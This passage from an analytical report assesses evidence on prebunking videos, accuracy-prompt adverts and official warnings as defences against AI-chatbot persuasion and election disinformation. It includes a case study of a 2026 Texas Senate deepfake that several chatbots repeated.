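The rows can't be used to rank the formats, because each experiment measured something different. The game's figures come only from ratings of misleading posts, so they may partly reflect greater suspicion of posts in general.

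The video's effect seems to last well, but in another of the experiments it was no longer detectable within two weeks. Testing people right after they watch may explain the difference, because it helps them remember what they learned. Maertens and colleagues count this testing as a kind of booster. People who see a video as an advert normally don't take a test afterwards, so 0.23 may be too high for them.

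Memory predicted the lasting effect better than motivation did. People who remembered more of the inoculation resisted misinformation better. A booster video that repeated only the warning improved neither memory nor motivation, while one that repeated only how to spot emotional manipulation produced the 0.44 in the table. These results fit poorly with McGuire's theory, which gives felt threat a central role, although Maertens and colleagues still think that motivation helps people learn the material in the first place. An authority would therefore do better to repeat the explanation as well as the warning, but a slogan such as "Stop and Consider" contains no explanation to repeat.

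People forgot fastest at the start, so the date of the last exposure matters. An election body that shows a video once, two months before polling day, should expect little of the effect to remain when people vote. Boosters can help, but the evidence for them is limited. In the climate experiment, people who read the text twice did better than the control group after 29 days, but their lead over people who read it once could have been due to chance. Maertens and colleagues caution that psychological inoculation protects people less than a medical vaccine does and wears off sooner.

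### Does this training fit AI persuasion?

Technique-based videos teach people to notice scapegoating, personal attacks and emotional manipulation. AI chatbots that change political opinions do so largely by packing in information, and researchers have often instructed them in experiments to be respectful and factual. The scapegoating video might help if a chatbot argues for lower immigration by blaming migrants for everything. If the chatbot instead calmly cites twenty figures on wages and housing, its argument contains no scapegoating for viewers to notice.

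The decontextualization video is the most relevant to the problem, because a one-sided selection of true facts also leaves out context. But its test items were cruder, such as a photo of a peaceful protest under a headline about a violent one. Learning to spot that mismatch may not help people notice that a chatbot has left out the three best studies on the other side.

Better discrimination would also do little against a persuader that mostly tells the truth. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 claims, 16 sound and 4 misleading, which is close to the average accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. A voter judges them at the rates in the worked example and accepts any claim she doesn't call misleading.

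| | Misleading claims accepted | Sound claims accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 1.6 | 11.2 | 12.8 |
| After, with better discrimination | 1.2 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| After, with more suspicion | 1.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 |

If every claim she accepted persuaded her equally, better discrimination would reduce the chatbot's effect by 3% and more suspicion would reduce it by 16%. Simchon and colleagues report better discrimination without added suspicion, which is good for public trust but would therefore give her almost no protection from the chatbot. More suspicion would protect her better, but mainly by making her reject true claims, and she would probably become more suspicious of official advice too.

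This calculation assumes that people judge each claim separately, but they might instead learn to ask what a persuader wants and discount the whole conversation. There is some evidence that the training helps with techniques it doesn't cover. In the EU study, the 50-second decontextualization video also improved ratings of scapegoating and discrediting items, which it hadn't mentioned. But those items were one-line statements with visible tricks, and the video also made people rate non-manipulative items in the scapegoating set as more manipulative.

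Issue-based inoculation is more promising. The climate experiment by Maertens and colleagues measured what people believed after reading a misleading message, which is much closer to testing persuasion than asking people to label posts is. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. A misleading petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who had read the inoculation text first, the estimate rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition, so the text must have persuaded them as well as protected them. A health agency could hope for a similar effect if it explained the evidence on a vaccine before a chatbot attacked the vaccine.

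However, the petition was a fixed text making essentially one claim, and the inoculation addressed that claim. A persuasive chatbot may make more than 25 claims in a conversation, and an authority can't refute them all in advance. If an inoculated voter types the counterargument she has learned, the chatbot can also concede the point and move to another, or dispute the counterargument with new figures. McGuire's fourth step, practice in arguing back, would matter most then, and passive messages give people the least of that practice.

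No published experiment appears to have inoculated people and then measured how far a persuasive AI moved their opinions. Orchinik and Rand, who note that little work has tested ways to protect users, came closest, but they used a general warning without a weakened example or a refutation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* proposes using inoculation to teach AI literacy and argues that people need to experience AI failures as well as read about them. This would be active inoculation, which may prepare people for a conversation better than a video would, but the paper does not measure persuasion.

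A proper test would need two chatbots, one arguing for a misleading claim and one for a well-supported claim, such as a health agency's advice on vaccines. If inoculation made both equally less persuasive, it would only have made people more suspicious, and the agency would lose as much influence as the misleading chatbot.

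## What happens when prebunking is sent out as advertising

People on social media can skip or scroll past a prebunking video, so an advert may fail even if the video works in controlled tests. Since 2021, researchers have run prebunking videos and similar messages as real adverts on YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and Twitter (now X). Some measured whether viewers could recognize a manipulation technique and others measured what people shared, but none measured whether viewers became harder to persuade.

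### Recognizing a technique on YouTube

For the field test in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, the researchers ran two of their videos, one about emotional language and one about false dichotomies, as skippable adverts in the US. Over 15 days, YouTube showed them to about 5.4 million adults who had recently watched political or news videos, and 967,347 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, a random 30% of those viewers saw one test question, which asked which technique a headline used. One headline, for example, claimed that a country must choose between better schools and tackling street crime.

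The researchers collected 22,632 answers, about half from people who had seen neither video. Viewers recognized the technique about 5% more often, typically 18 hours after watching. The standardized effect was 0.09, or at most 4.5 percentage points, just under the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) put this result at 5–10% in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, but only one of the six headlines came near 10%.

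This is a good result by advertising standards. According to a Google benchmark quoted in the University of Bristol's *Experiment on YouTube shows potential to ‘inoculate’ millions of users against misinformation*, YouTube adverts typically raise brand awareness by no more than 1% in surveys of this size.

One weakness of the comparison is that the control group, though demographically similar to the viewers, included people who would have skipped the advert. People who watch 30 seconds on false dichotomies may already be better at spotting them. Every test headline was manipulative, so the study can't show whether viewers also started seeing manipulation techniques in sound headlines, as participants did in the 12-country experiment by Biddlestone and colleagues.

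The gain also applies only to the 18% who watched for 30 seconds. If the rest learned nothing, the average gain among everyone who saw the advert was at most 0.8 points.

### One question on Instagram

Van der Linden's team made a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, built around the fake headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". In February 2025, it reached 375,597 Instagram users in the UK aged 18 to 34. One to ten days after the advert, the researchers polled the 45,285 people who had watched at least half of it, along with a control group who had not seen it, asking whether a headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of the 403 viewers who answered, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of the 403 who answered in the control group.

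That 21-point gap is over four times the gain on YouTube, but the test was much cruder. It used one headline with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50% on average. The control group scored lower than that, so most of them thought the headline was a false dilemma. A viewer who remembered only that the video was about fear could have picked the right answer.

Five months later, the researchers polled both groups again and found a gap of 22 points. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the gap lasted because a lesson about one technique is easy to remember. But its stability is also a reason to doubt that the video caused all of it. The effects that Maertens and colleagues tracked mostly shrank within a month, whereas a difference that already existed between the groups can last indefinitely.

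The people polled in the two groups may well have differed before the treatment group saw the video. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow true randomization, so the researchers put people born in April, July or October in the control group, which is close to random. But they then polled only the 12% of the treatment group who had watched half the video, and applied no such filter to the control group. Fewer than 1% of the people polled in either group answered, which could have made the two sets of respondents differ even more.

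Viewers were also about three times as likely to click a link to learn more, at 0.31% of impressions (showings of an advert) against 0.11%. The same filter affects this result, since people who watch more of a video are probably also keener to read about it.

### The EU campaign of 2024

The videos that Biddlestone and colleagues tested came from the largest known prebunking campaign. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* describes the campaign, which the organization ran with Google and Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats. From 15 May to 19 June 2024, around the European elections, they bought adverts on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Poland. The adverts targeted people aged 45 and over, and reached every YouTube user in that age group in those countries.

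The campaign's headline reach of over 120 million people seems to count someone who saw all three of its videos as three people. The report's appendix lists reach separately for each video, and those figures add up to about 124 million, including a smaller campaign in Hungary. In Germany, for example, each video reached about 13 million people. The number of different people reached could therefore be as low as 41 million.

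YouTube asked a random sample of viewers one question within 48 hours of seeing a video, and asked control groups who had not seen the videos the same question. It received 304,565 responses from France, Germany, Italy and Poland. On average, viewers recognized the technique 1.53 percentage points more often than the control groups, so roughly one viewer in 65 answered correctly because of the video. One of the videos had no effect in Germany, and two had none in Poland.

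Moonshot multiplied these gains by each video's reach and concluded that at least 1.5 million viewers had improved. This figure again counts a person three times if they got better at spotting all three techniques. The gains were also measured within two days of watching, but many people saw the adverts weeks before they voted.

Moonshot doesn't say what the campaign cost. Ads in the Instagram study cost $8.25 per thousand impressions, and at that price 124 million impressions would cost about $1 million. At the YouTube study's price of 5 cents per 30-second view, 124 million views would cost about $6 million. The actual cost could fall outside this range, because the 124 million figure measures reach, not impressions or full views, and these estimates exclude the cost of producing the videos in 27 languages.

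Moonshot also asked people across the EU whom they would trust to deliver such a campaign. They trusted industry experts and scientific and academic organizations more than governments, and ranked politicians near the bottom. A public authority might therefore do better to have a university or scientific body present its videos.

### Two campaigns on X

Better recognition matters more if it changes what people do. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, notes that the few field studies of prebunking had not measured behaviour such as sharing. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) later reported behavioural results from two advertising campaigns on X, run in September 2021 and September 2022.

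Researchers drew up lists totalling 967,640 accounts and divided the accounts between a 30-second inoculation video about emotional manipulation and a control video about children's learning. They measured the emotions in people's posts and retweets, and the reliability of the news sites people linked to. The inoculation video made no meaningful difference to the emotions or to the reliability of the sites. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the links in each group led to unreliable sites.

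The trouble is that few of these people saw the video. For privacy reasons, X used "fuzzy matching", which meant that only about 30% of the listed accounts were in the audience for the adverts. X filled the rest of the audience with other users. Of the people targeted, only about 25% were shown the video. Roozenbeek and colleagues multiply the two:

> share of listed accounts exposed = 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, or 7.5%

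The intention-to-treat effect is therefore only 7.5% of the effect on those who saw the video. Suppose the video made people who saw it post 10% fewer links to unreliable sites. Across the whole group, the fall would be 0.075 × 10% = 0.75%. The control group in the first campaign posted 39,361 such links, so the expected drop would be about 295. The treatment group posted 306 fewer, but it posted fewer links of every kind, and the unreliable share was no lower. A real 10% effect on viewers would have been almost impossible to tell from ordinary variation.

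Low exposure also greatly reduces the study's statistical power. When an effect shrinks by some factor, the sample needed to detect it grows by the square of that factor. Here the effect shrinks about 13-fold, so a study needs about 178 times as many people. The 967,640 accounts therefore provide roughly as much information as 5,400 people who had all watched their assigned video. Even this estimate is optimistic, because some of the control group may have seen the inoculation video as a result of fuzzy matching.

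Even 7.5% may be too high. In the second campaign, X recorded 39,067 views of the inoculation video. If 30% of those views came from listed accounts, and each of those accounts viewed it once, then about 11,700 of the 323,993 accounts in the group saw the video, or 3.6%.

The researchers had planned another study, but the money left in their advertising account disappeared without warning. They had also invited people from the first campaign to take a survey on recognizing manipulation, and got 68 usable answers.

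Roozenbeek and colleagues reasonably blame the null result on how the video was delivered, since it had worked in several controlled experiments. But better delivery might not have changed sharing much either. As they point out, the advert has to reach someone who would otherwise have unknowingly shared a misleading post, and that person must watch the video and then come across the post before forgetting the lesson. They cite research suggesting that most people who share misinformation do so for partisan reasons or out of habit, and learning to spot manipulation gives such people little reason to stop.

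The choice of accounts probably made things worse. The paper describes the audience as people who had shared misinformation, but according to its methods section, the researchers recruited *followers* of users with flagged posts. Many of those followers may never have shared misinformation.

### Opposite results from the same data

The X campaigns showed no consistent effect, but they produced many statistically significant results. Roozenbeek and colleagues measured how much each emotion in people's retweets changed after the second campaign began, then subtracted the control group's change from the treatment group's. They repeated this for several time windows.

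Over the whole period, the groups differed significantly on most emotions. This is hard to believe, because an earlier study had found that the video's effect on recognition faded within 48 hours. With windows of 24 or 12 hours on each side of the start, some emotions rose and others fell in no sensible pattern, and the groups did not differ in anger, fear or disgust, the emotions the video warns about. The size and direction of the effects changed again with windows of six and three hours, and the effects almost vanished with a one-hour window.

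The researchers tried a second method, which used the control group to predict what the treatment group would have retweeted without the video. In one version of this analysis, the video caused a small but statistically significant increase in angry and sad retweets, whereas the first method had suggested a decrease.

With so few people exposed, nearly all of this must be noise. A single hour-by-hour comparison in the paper involved 576 tests, and at the 1% significance level about six of them should look significant by chance. Someone who chose the time window after seeing the data could have cited a significant result as evidence that prebunking works or that it backfires. Roozenbeek and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how long the effect should last and committing to an analysis that fits. This is even more important for an authority that evaluates its own campaign, because it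 has an interest in finding that the money was well spent.

### Reminders to think about accuracy

An accuracy prompt is a short message that reminds people to consider whether something is true before they share it. It is probably the closest thing to a slogan like "Stop and Consider" that anyone has tested at scale, though it isn't inoculation. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports experiments on Facebook and Twitter.

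The Facebook experiment has the best design of any of these field studies. In early 2023, researchers at Meta randomly assigned 33 million US users to see either accuracy prompts or ordinary adverts in the same advertising slots. Users in the prompt group saw an average of 3.2 prompts over three weeks. The researchers compared what the two groups shared in the hour after the first prompt appeared or, for the control group, would have appeared.

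Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the prompt reduced the probability of sharing any in that hour by 2.6% in relative terms. Because that probability was already low, at most about six fewer people in every 10,000 of these recent sharers shared misinformation. (The paper is inconsistent about its units, and the other reading gives six in 100,000.) The prompt had no detectable effect on the other 93.5% of users, or on how many other posts people shared. Over the full three weeks, it had no detectable effect on whether people shared misinformation.

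The warning about time windows applies here too, since the result depends on looking at a single hour. But an hour is a sensible choice for a reminder that people may forget as soon as they close the app, and Lin and Pennycook also report the three-week result. The prompts probably work briefly and then wear off.

On Twitter, the researchers showed people about three prompts a day for at least eight days, using 50 different videos so that viewers wouldn't learn to ignore them. The three experiments included 75,763 active users, most of whom had recently shared links to low-quality sites or posts about conspiracy theories. The treatment group shared 3.7% less low-quality content. Only about 60% of that group saw any of the adverts, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 6.3%. If only 7.5% had seen them, as in the X campaigns, the same effect on viewers would have reduced the whole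 group's sharing of low-quality content by about 0.5%.

A fourth experiment, with 81,290 people who had not recently shared low-quality links, found no reduction. Pooling all four experiments gives a fall of about 0.8%, which could easily be chance. Lin and Pennycook argue for analysing the fourth separately, because a prompt can't stop people from sharing what they weren't going to share. The Facebook results support their argument. But the pooled figure may be more relevant to an authority, because a mass campaign mostly reaches people like those in the fourth experiment. A government that targeted adverts at citizens who had shared low-quality links would face serious objections.

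### What a cheap advert buys

These campaigns paid very little per view. The table compares their spending with their measured gains, assuming the measurements are accurate.

| Campaign | Cost per view | Gain in recognition | Cost per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | $0.05 for 30 seconds | At most 4.5 points | At least $1.10 |
| Instagram | $0.16 for half the video | 21 points | $0.76 |
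| X | $0.11 for any view | None detected | – |

About a dollar for each extra person who can name a technique is good value if that is the aim. There is fairly good evidence that adverts can achieve this, at least for a day or two and with gains of a few points. But the tests asked people directly which technique a headline used. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) question whether people also notice techniques when nobody asks, and they report their finding in the title of their paper, *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*.

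None of these campaigns measured attitudes, so there is no comparable price for making someone harder to persuade. The best evidence on sharing is a small reduction among recent sharers. It lasted about an hour after a single prompt, or as long as the prompts continued. Chatbots persuade people in private conversations that needn't involve sharing anything, so even this benefit may not carry over.

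A cheap advert might have given little protection to the people who received the campaign texts in Wisconsin. Suppose the election authority had shown the YouTube videos to all 1.1 million of them. At the rates in the YouTube study, about 18% would have watched for 30 seconds, at a total cost of around $10,000. Those viewers would have included about 1,800 of the 10,000 people who went on to chat with the bot. At most 80 of those 1,800 would have recognized a technique they would otherwise have missed, and only if the bot used one that the videos covered and they chatted with it soon after watching.

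Even at low prices, the cost of repeating a message adds up. Showing someone three accuracy prompts a day for a month takes about 90 impressions. At the Instagram price, that costs 74 cents per person, or about $30 million for a country with 40 million voters. If the Twitter results carried over, the campaign would reduce low-quality sharing by about 4% among people who had recently shared such content, with no detectable effect on anyone else.

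## Official information campaigns and crisis communication

Companies and researchers, rather than governments, paid for most of the prebunking adverts with published results. A public authority sends messages under its own name, which only some citizens trust. It can text everyone on a vaccination register or set off an alert on every phone in a county. When a false story breaks in the last days of a campaign, people may expect it to respond.

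### Whether the sender's name matters

The Europeans Moonshot surveyed said they would trust scientists more than governments to run a prebunking campaign, but that doesn't mean a government's name weakens the message. *How the European Commission can use behavioural insights to combat misinformation* summarizes an experiment that directly tested whether it does.

In October 2022, researchers showed 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland an online news article that made one of six false claims, for instance that the planet hasn't warmed since 1998 or that the COVID-19 vaccine doesn't work. Some people read a prebunk describing common misleading strategies before the article, others read a debunk after it, and a control group read only the article. Half of the prebunks and debunks named the European Commission as their source, and the rest named no source.

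The table shows the percentage-point change in the proportion of people who said they would share the article to express agreement with it.

| | No source named | European Commission named |
|---|---|---|
| Debunk | −9.2 | −7.1 |
| Prebunk | −5.8 | −4.4 |

All four messages also reduced agreement with the false claim by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points and lowered the article's credibility rating by more than 1 point on a 0-to-16 scale.

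Debunks reduced agreement by about 2 points more than prebunks did, and strong agreement by about 1 point more. But the prebunks only described the misleading strategies, while the debunks also rebutted the specific claim. The debunks' advantage may therefore come more from addressing the claim than from waiting until people have seen it.

Naming the Commission made no significant difference on average. The named messages look a little weaker in the table, but that could be chance. The debunk that named the Commission lowered the article's credibility less than the same debunk without a name among people with little trust in the EU, and more among people with high trust. This pattern did not appear for prebunks or for people's willingness to share the article.

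The finding about distrustful people is fairly weak. The study measured trust after the messages, which could already have changed it, and when countries were analyzed separately, the pattern was significant only in Greece. The finding supports letting doctors or universities deliver some corrections, but it doesn't justify an authority keeping quiet.

Everyone in the experiment received the message right before or after the article, so an advert would do less. The experiment used only false articles, so it didn't measure whether people became more suspicious of true ones. It also didn't test persuasion that can adapt to the message, whereas a chatbot that had argued against a vaccine could read the Commission's debunk and reply to it.

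### How much official messages achieve at scale

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two US "nudge units", teams that help government agencies redesign letters, emails and forms so that more people act on them. On average, the redesigned message raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, an 8% increase over the control group. In comparable studies from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, or 33%.

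DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals tend to publish statistically significant results, and a small study produces one only when its estimated effect is large. The nudge units, by contrast, reported every trial. An authority that plans a campaign around a published effect should probably expect only a fraction of it, even before allowing for people who never open the letter.

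Official advertising has similarly small effects. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 819 randomized experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which public health organizations advertised COVID-19 vaccines. The campaigns cost about $40 million and reached 2.1 billion people. They shifted self-reported beliefs by close to 1%, at a cost of about $3.41 per person influenced. That is far below the $48 to $75 per persuaded voter that Chen and colleagues estimated for chatbots, but changing someone's answer to one survey question is much easier than lastingly changing their vote.

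Trials of text messages have produced some of the clearest results, because researchers can check vaccination records. Two of the trials below are megastudies, which test many versions of a message on the same population at once.

| Trial | People | Vaccine | Effect of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart pharmacies (Milkman and colleagues, 2022) | 689,693 | Flu | 2.0 points |
| CVS pharmacies (Milkman and colleagues, 2024) | 3.66 million | COVID-19 booster | 1.05 points |
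| UCLA Health, first reminder (Dai and colleagues, 2021) | 93,354 | COVID-19 | 3.57 points |
| Rhode Island (Rabb and colleagues, 2022) | About 142,000 | COVID-19 | None detected |

The relative increase was larger for the CVS texts (21%) than at Walmart (6.8%) because only about 5% of the CVS control group got a booster within the 30 days studied, so one extra percentage point was a large proportion. If all 3.66 million people had received a text, a gain of 1.05 points would have meant about 38,000 extra boosters, well worth the price of the texts.

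These results don't show that the texts changed anyone's mind. The most effective Walmart messages told people that a flu shot was waiting for them, which is useful to someone who already wants one. At UCLA, adding a video meant to reduce hesitancy had no effect beyond that of the reminder. Rhode Island texted people who were still unvaccinated after vaccines had been available for months, when most willing people had already had theirs. The simplest explanation is that reminders help people who are willing but forgetful, a different group from those whom a chatbot has talked out of a vaccine.

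These trials also didn't include an organized opponent sending messages designed to counteract the official text. People may well have heard anti-vaccine arguments elsewhere, but the treatment and control groups would have heard them equally often. A useful trial would randomize exposure to both a persuasive chatbot and the official message, then check vaccination records.

### Warnings in an emergency

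A health agency has weeks to promote flu shots, but in an emergency it may have only minutes to reach people. The standard account of how people respond to warnings comes from research on floods, storms and chemical accidents, which Mileti and Sorensen brought together in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990).

Before people act on a warning, they have to receive it, understand it, believe it and see that it applies to them. Most also confirm it by looking out of the window, phoning a relative or turning on the news. Some people drop out at each step, so if 80% got through each of the five, only about 33% would act (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

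Confirmation is the step officials most often forget. Checking a surprising message with someone else is sensible, but it takes time, and a vague warning leaves more to check. Mileti and Sorensen advise officials to state the hazard, the place, the time, the source and what to do. "Boil tap water in the east of the city until Friday" covers nearly all of these in eleven words. "Stop and Consider" doesn't name a hazard or make clear how much consideration is enough.

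Speed matters for the same reason. People look for confirmation as soon as they hear something alarming, and if the authority hasn't spoken, they will use whatever they find, which is increasingly a chatbot's answer.

When a falsehood concerns voting itself, an election body can respond with a clear message that anyone can check. If a chatbot gives the wrong closing time, for example, the election body can announce that polling stations are open until 8 pm. Public authorities have no equivalent message for a one-sided chatbot conversation about immigration. The risk there is that someone might change their mind, and a public body can't reasonably tell people not to do that.

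False alarms also do harm. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly alerted phones across the state to an incoming ballistic missile. The agency posted on Twitter within about 15 minutes that there was no threat, but it had no cancellation message ready and took 38 minutes to send a correction to the phones that had received the alert.

It is less clear whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning. Simmons and Sutter (*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, 2009) estimated that expected tornado deaths are 12–29% higher when an area's false-alarm rate is one standard deviation higher. Dow and Cutter (*Crying Wolf*, 1998) found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether coastal residents evacuated for a hurricane. Perhaps people forgive a false alarm when they can see why officials raised it, as when television coverage shows a hurricane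 turning away at the last moment.

The equivalent in political communication is calling a true story fake. In October 2020, 51 former US intelligence officials wrote that the release of emails said to be from Hunter Biden's laptop had the hallmarks of a Russian operation, but admitted they had no evidence of Russian involvement. The laptop turned out to be real. The signatories had left government, but critics have cited the letter ever since as a reason to distrust official claims about foreign interference. Voters can't see the reasoning behind such a mistake as they can with a hurricane warning, so I expect it to do more lasting damage.

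### When people hear both sides

Emergency officials rarely have to argue with someone who denies that a flood is coming, but political messages usually face opposition. In the best-known experiments on competing political messages, *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman gave people arguments for and against a proposal to limit urban growth. They had already tested which arguments people found weak and which they found strong, such as preserving open space (for) and economic costs (against).

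A strong argument heard alone moved opinion, but two strong arguments on opposite sides left people roughly where they would have been without either. Repeating a weak argument didn't make up for its weakness, and setting a weak argument against a strong one could even push people towards the strong side. An authority with a weak argument may therefore do better to say nothing than to advertise it heavily.

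*Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) presented competing messages at different times. Most people gave more weight to the most recent message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who evaluated each argument as they read it formed firmer opinions, and the earlier message continued to influence them.

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot moves opinion by 10 points and an official text moves it 7 points the other way. The effects are additive, and each shrinks to 40% of its original size after a month.

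| Timing | Chatbot | Official text | Net effect on polling day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both just before polling day | +10 | −7 | +3 |
| Official text a month earlier | +10 | −2.8 | +7.2 |
| Chatbot a month earlier | +4 | −7 | −3 |

The same two messages produce anything from a 7-point gain for the chatbot to a 3-point loss, depending only on their order. The 7-point figure is based on everyone reading the official text, which can't be counted on.

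It is also harder for authorities to have the last word against a chatbot than against a leaflet, because a voter who sees the official text can paste it into the chat and ask what's wrong with it. Someone who has spent nine minutes typing out their reasons has probably been evaluating the arguments while doing so, much like the people in the 2010 experiments whose first impressions lasted. Nobody has tested that directly, but if it's true, a late official message would achieve less than the table suggests.

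### The fabricated video in Texas

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an account on X posted two videos of a man posing as a former pupil of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate. The man falsely accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012. The videos had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours, according to figures from the company Alethea quoted in YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

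Fact-checkers and private research groups debunked the videos fairly quickly. The decisive evidence was a phone call on 21 October, in which the real former pupil told Lead Stories that he wasn't the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). An AI-detection tool also rated both videos more than 99% likely to be AI-generated. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, published its own check by early that afternoon, Texas time. The same day, the research firm Graphika attributed the videos with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russian operation.

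By then, chatbots were already repeating the accusation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that NewsGuard asked about the accusation almost 24 hours after the video appeared, and that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) all repeated the falsehood. The pages that AI Overview cited didn't mention the accusation.

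Jessica Brandt, who wrote the analysis and once ran the US intelligence community's center on foreign influence, blames a "data void", a subject on which reliable information doesn't exist yet. Consistent with that explanation, Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October and found no report of the accusation from any established outlet. Editors had good reason not to publish an unverified smear, but this left the chatbots with little else to draw on.

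Chatbots do better with older falsehoods. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers asked 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the chatbots did surprisingly well. But publishing a correction does not guarantee accurate answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims.

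The official response was much more limited. On 16 October, four days before the video, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had issued a general alert about AI-powered cyberattacks on the midterms (EconoTimes, *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms*, 2026). Texans could not learn from it whether this particular video was real.

On 21 October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said after a classified briefing that Russia was targeting Democrats. Warner mentioned news reports that fake AI adverts were hurting Talarico, according to KSL's *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*. The White House and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) didn't immediately comment.

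Warner's remark was a weak correction. US political groups had also been running AI-generated adverts about Talarico. PolitiFact describes one in which an AI version of him reads posts he had actually written. A voter who heard only that "fake advertisements" were circulating couldn't have known which of these videos was a fabrication.

The next day, an unnamed US official told The New York Times that Russia had stepped up its efforts, according to Austin (2026) in *Russian Group Was Behind AI-Generated Video of Man Falsely Accusing James Talarico*. Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, found no statement from ODNI, the FBI or CISA naming Russia by the night before the election. Shalev's newsletter is openly partisan, and it is hard to prove that no statement was made, but none appears in the other coverage either.

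Officials had handled a nearly identical case differently two years earlier, when Storm-1516 spread a false accusation of abuse against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Within about a week, ODNI officials told reporters that Russia was behind it.

Nobody has published a measurement of how the Talarico video or its corrections affected voters. CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) reports that he won, but he might have won by more without the video, or the video might have made no difference. Shalev puts the video's total views at more than 1.3 million by election day, which means roughly two-thirds came in the first 24 hours. Even a perfect correction on the second day would have come too late for most of those views.

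The case shows that a chatbot can fail people when they try to confirm information, which is what "Stop and Consider" recommends. It is not an example of personalized persuasion, because the video was a mass message and the chatbots' poor answer to a question was not an attempt to change anyone's vote.

### Deciding when to make an announcement

A standing protocol sets in advance who speaks, on what evidence and through which channel. Taiwan has the simplest one, the "222 policy", under which the government releases 200 words and two photos within two hours of detecting disinformation, according to The Cipher Brief. If the Texas video had gathered views at a steady rate, it would have had about 70,000 after two hours instead of 850,000.

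A two-hour response is realistic only if the authority already knows the truth. In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone destroying ballots marked for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The county's election board was able to declare it fake the same day because its staff knew what their own ballots and envelopes looked like. The FBI, ODNI and CISA attributed the video to Russia a day later. But no agency has records that could disprove an accusation about what happened in a classroom in 2012. For a claim like that, an authority can say early on who posted it and that nobody has verified it, and leave the checking to people who can reach the witnesses.

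Under Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, introduced in 2019, civil servants decide whether to warn the public about a threat to an election, and ministers running for re-election have no say. During a campaign, the security agencies brief a panel of five senior civil servants, including the head of the civil service and the prime minister's national security adviser. If the five agree that an incident threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election, they inform the party leaders and Elections Canada, and then the public.

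That keeps politicians out of the decision, but the threshold for an announcement is very high, and the panel made none in 2019 or 2021. In 2021, misleading claims about the Conservative MP Kenny Chiu and his proposal for a register of foreign agents spread through Chinese-language media. Chiu lost his seat, although nobody can show that the claims caused his defeat. A fake video about one Senate candidate would probably have fallen below the Canadian threshold too.

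In the 2025 election, Canada added regular press briefings by its election security task force, an approach better suited to smaller incidents. The task force disclosed such incidents, including a Chinese-linked operation on WeChat about Mark Carney, while making clear that they didn't threaten the election as a whole. Regular briefings also make each announcement less newsworthy, because when officials speak only in a crisis, their decision to speak becomes news too.

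Attackers often want publicity. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed researchers at Clemson University who had tracked Storm-1516's stories about Ukraine's president into Google searches. On this view, Russian operations now mainly try to change what people talk about. Texas has more than 18 million registered voters, so even if each of the video's 1.3 million views came from a different voter, over 90% of voters never saw it. An alert to every phone in the state would have told most voters about the accusation for the first time.

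The danger that a correction will spread the false claim is easy to exaggerate. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?*, found that people who first encountered a false claim in a correction didn't come to believe it more than people who had never heard it. But those claims were fairly dull, and an accusation of child abuse may harm someone's reputation in ways that a survey about beliefs doesn't measure. A sensible compromise is to publish a detailed correction where people go to check, including the pages that chatbots and search engines draw on, and to reserve mass alerts for falsehoods about how to vote.

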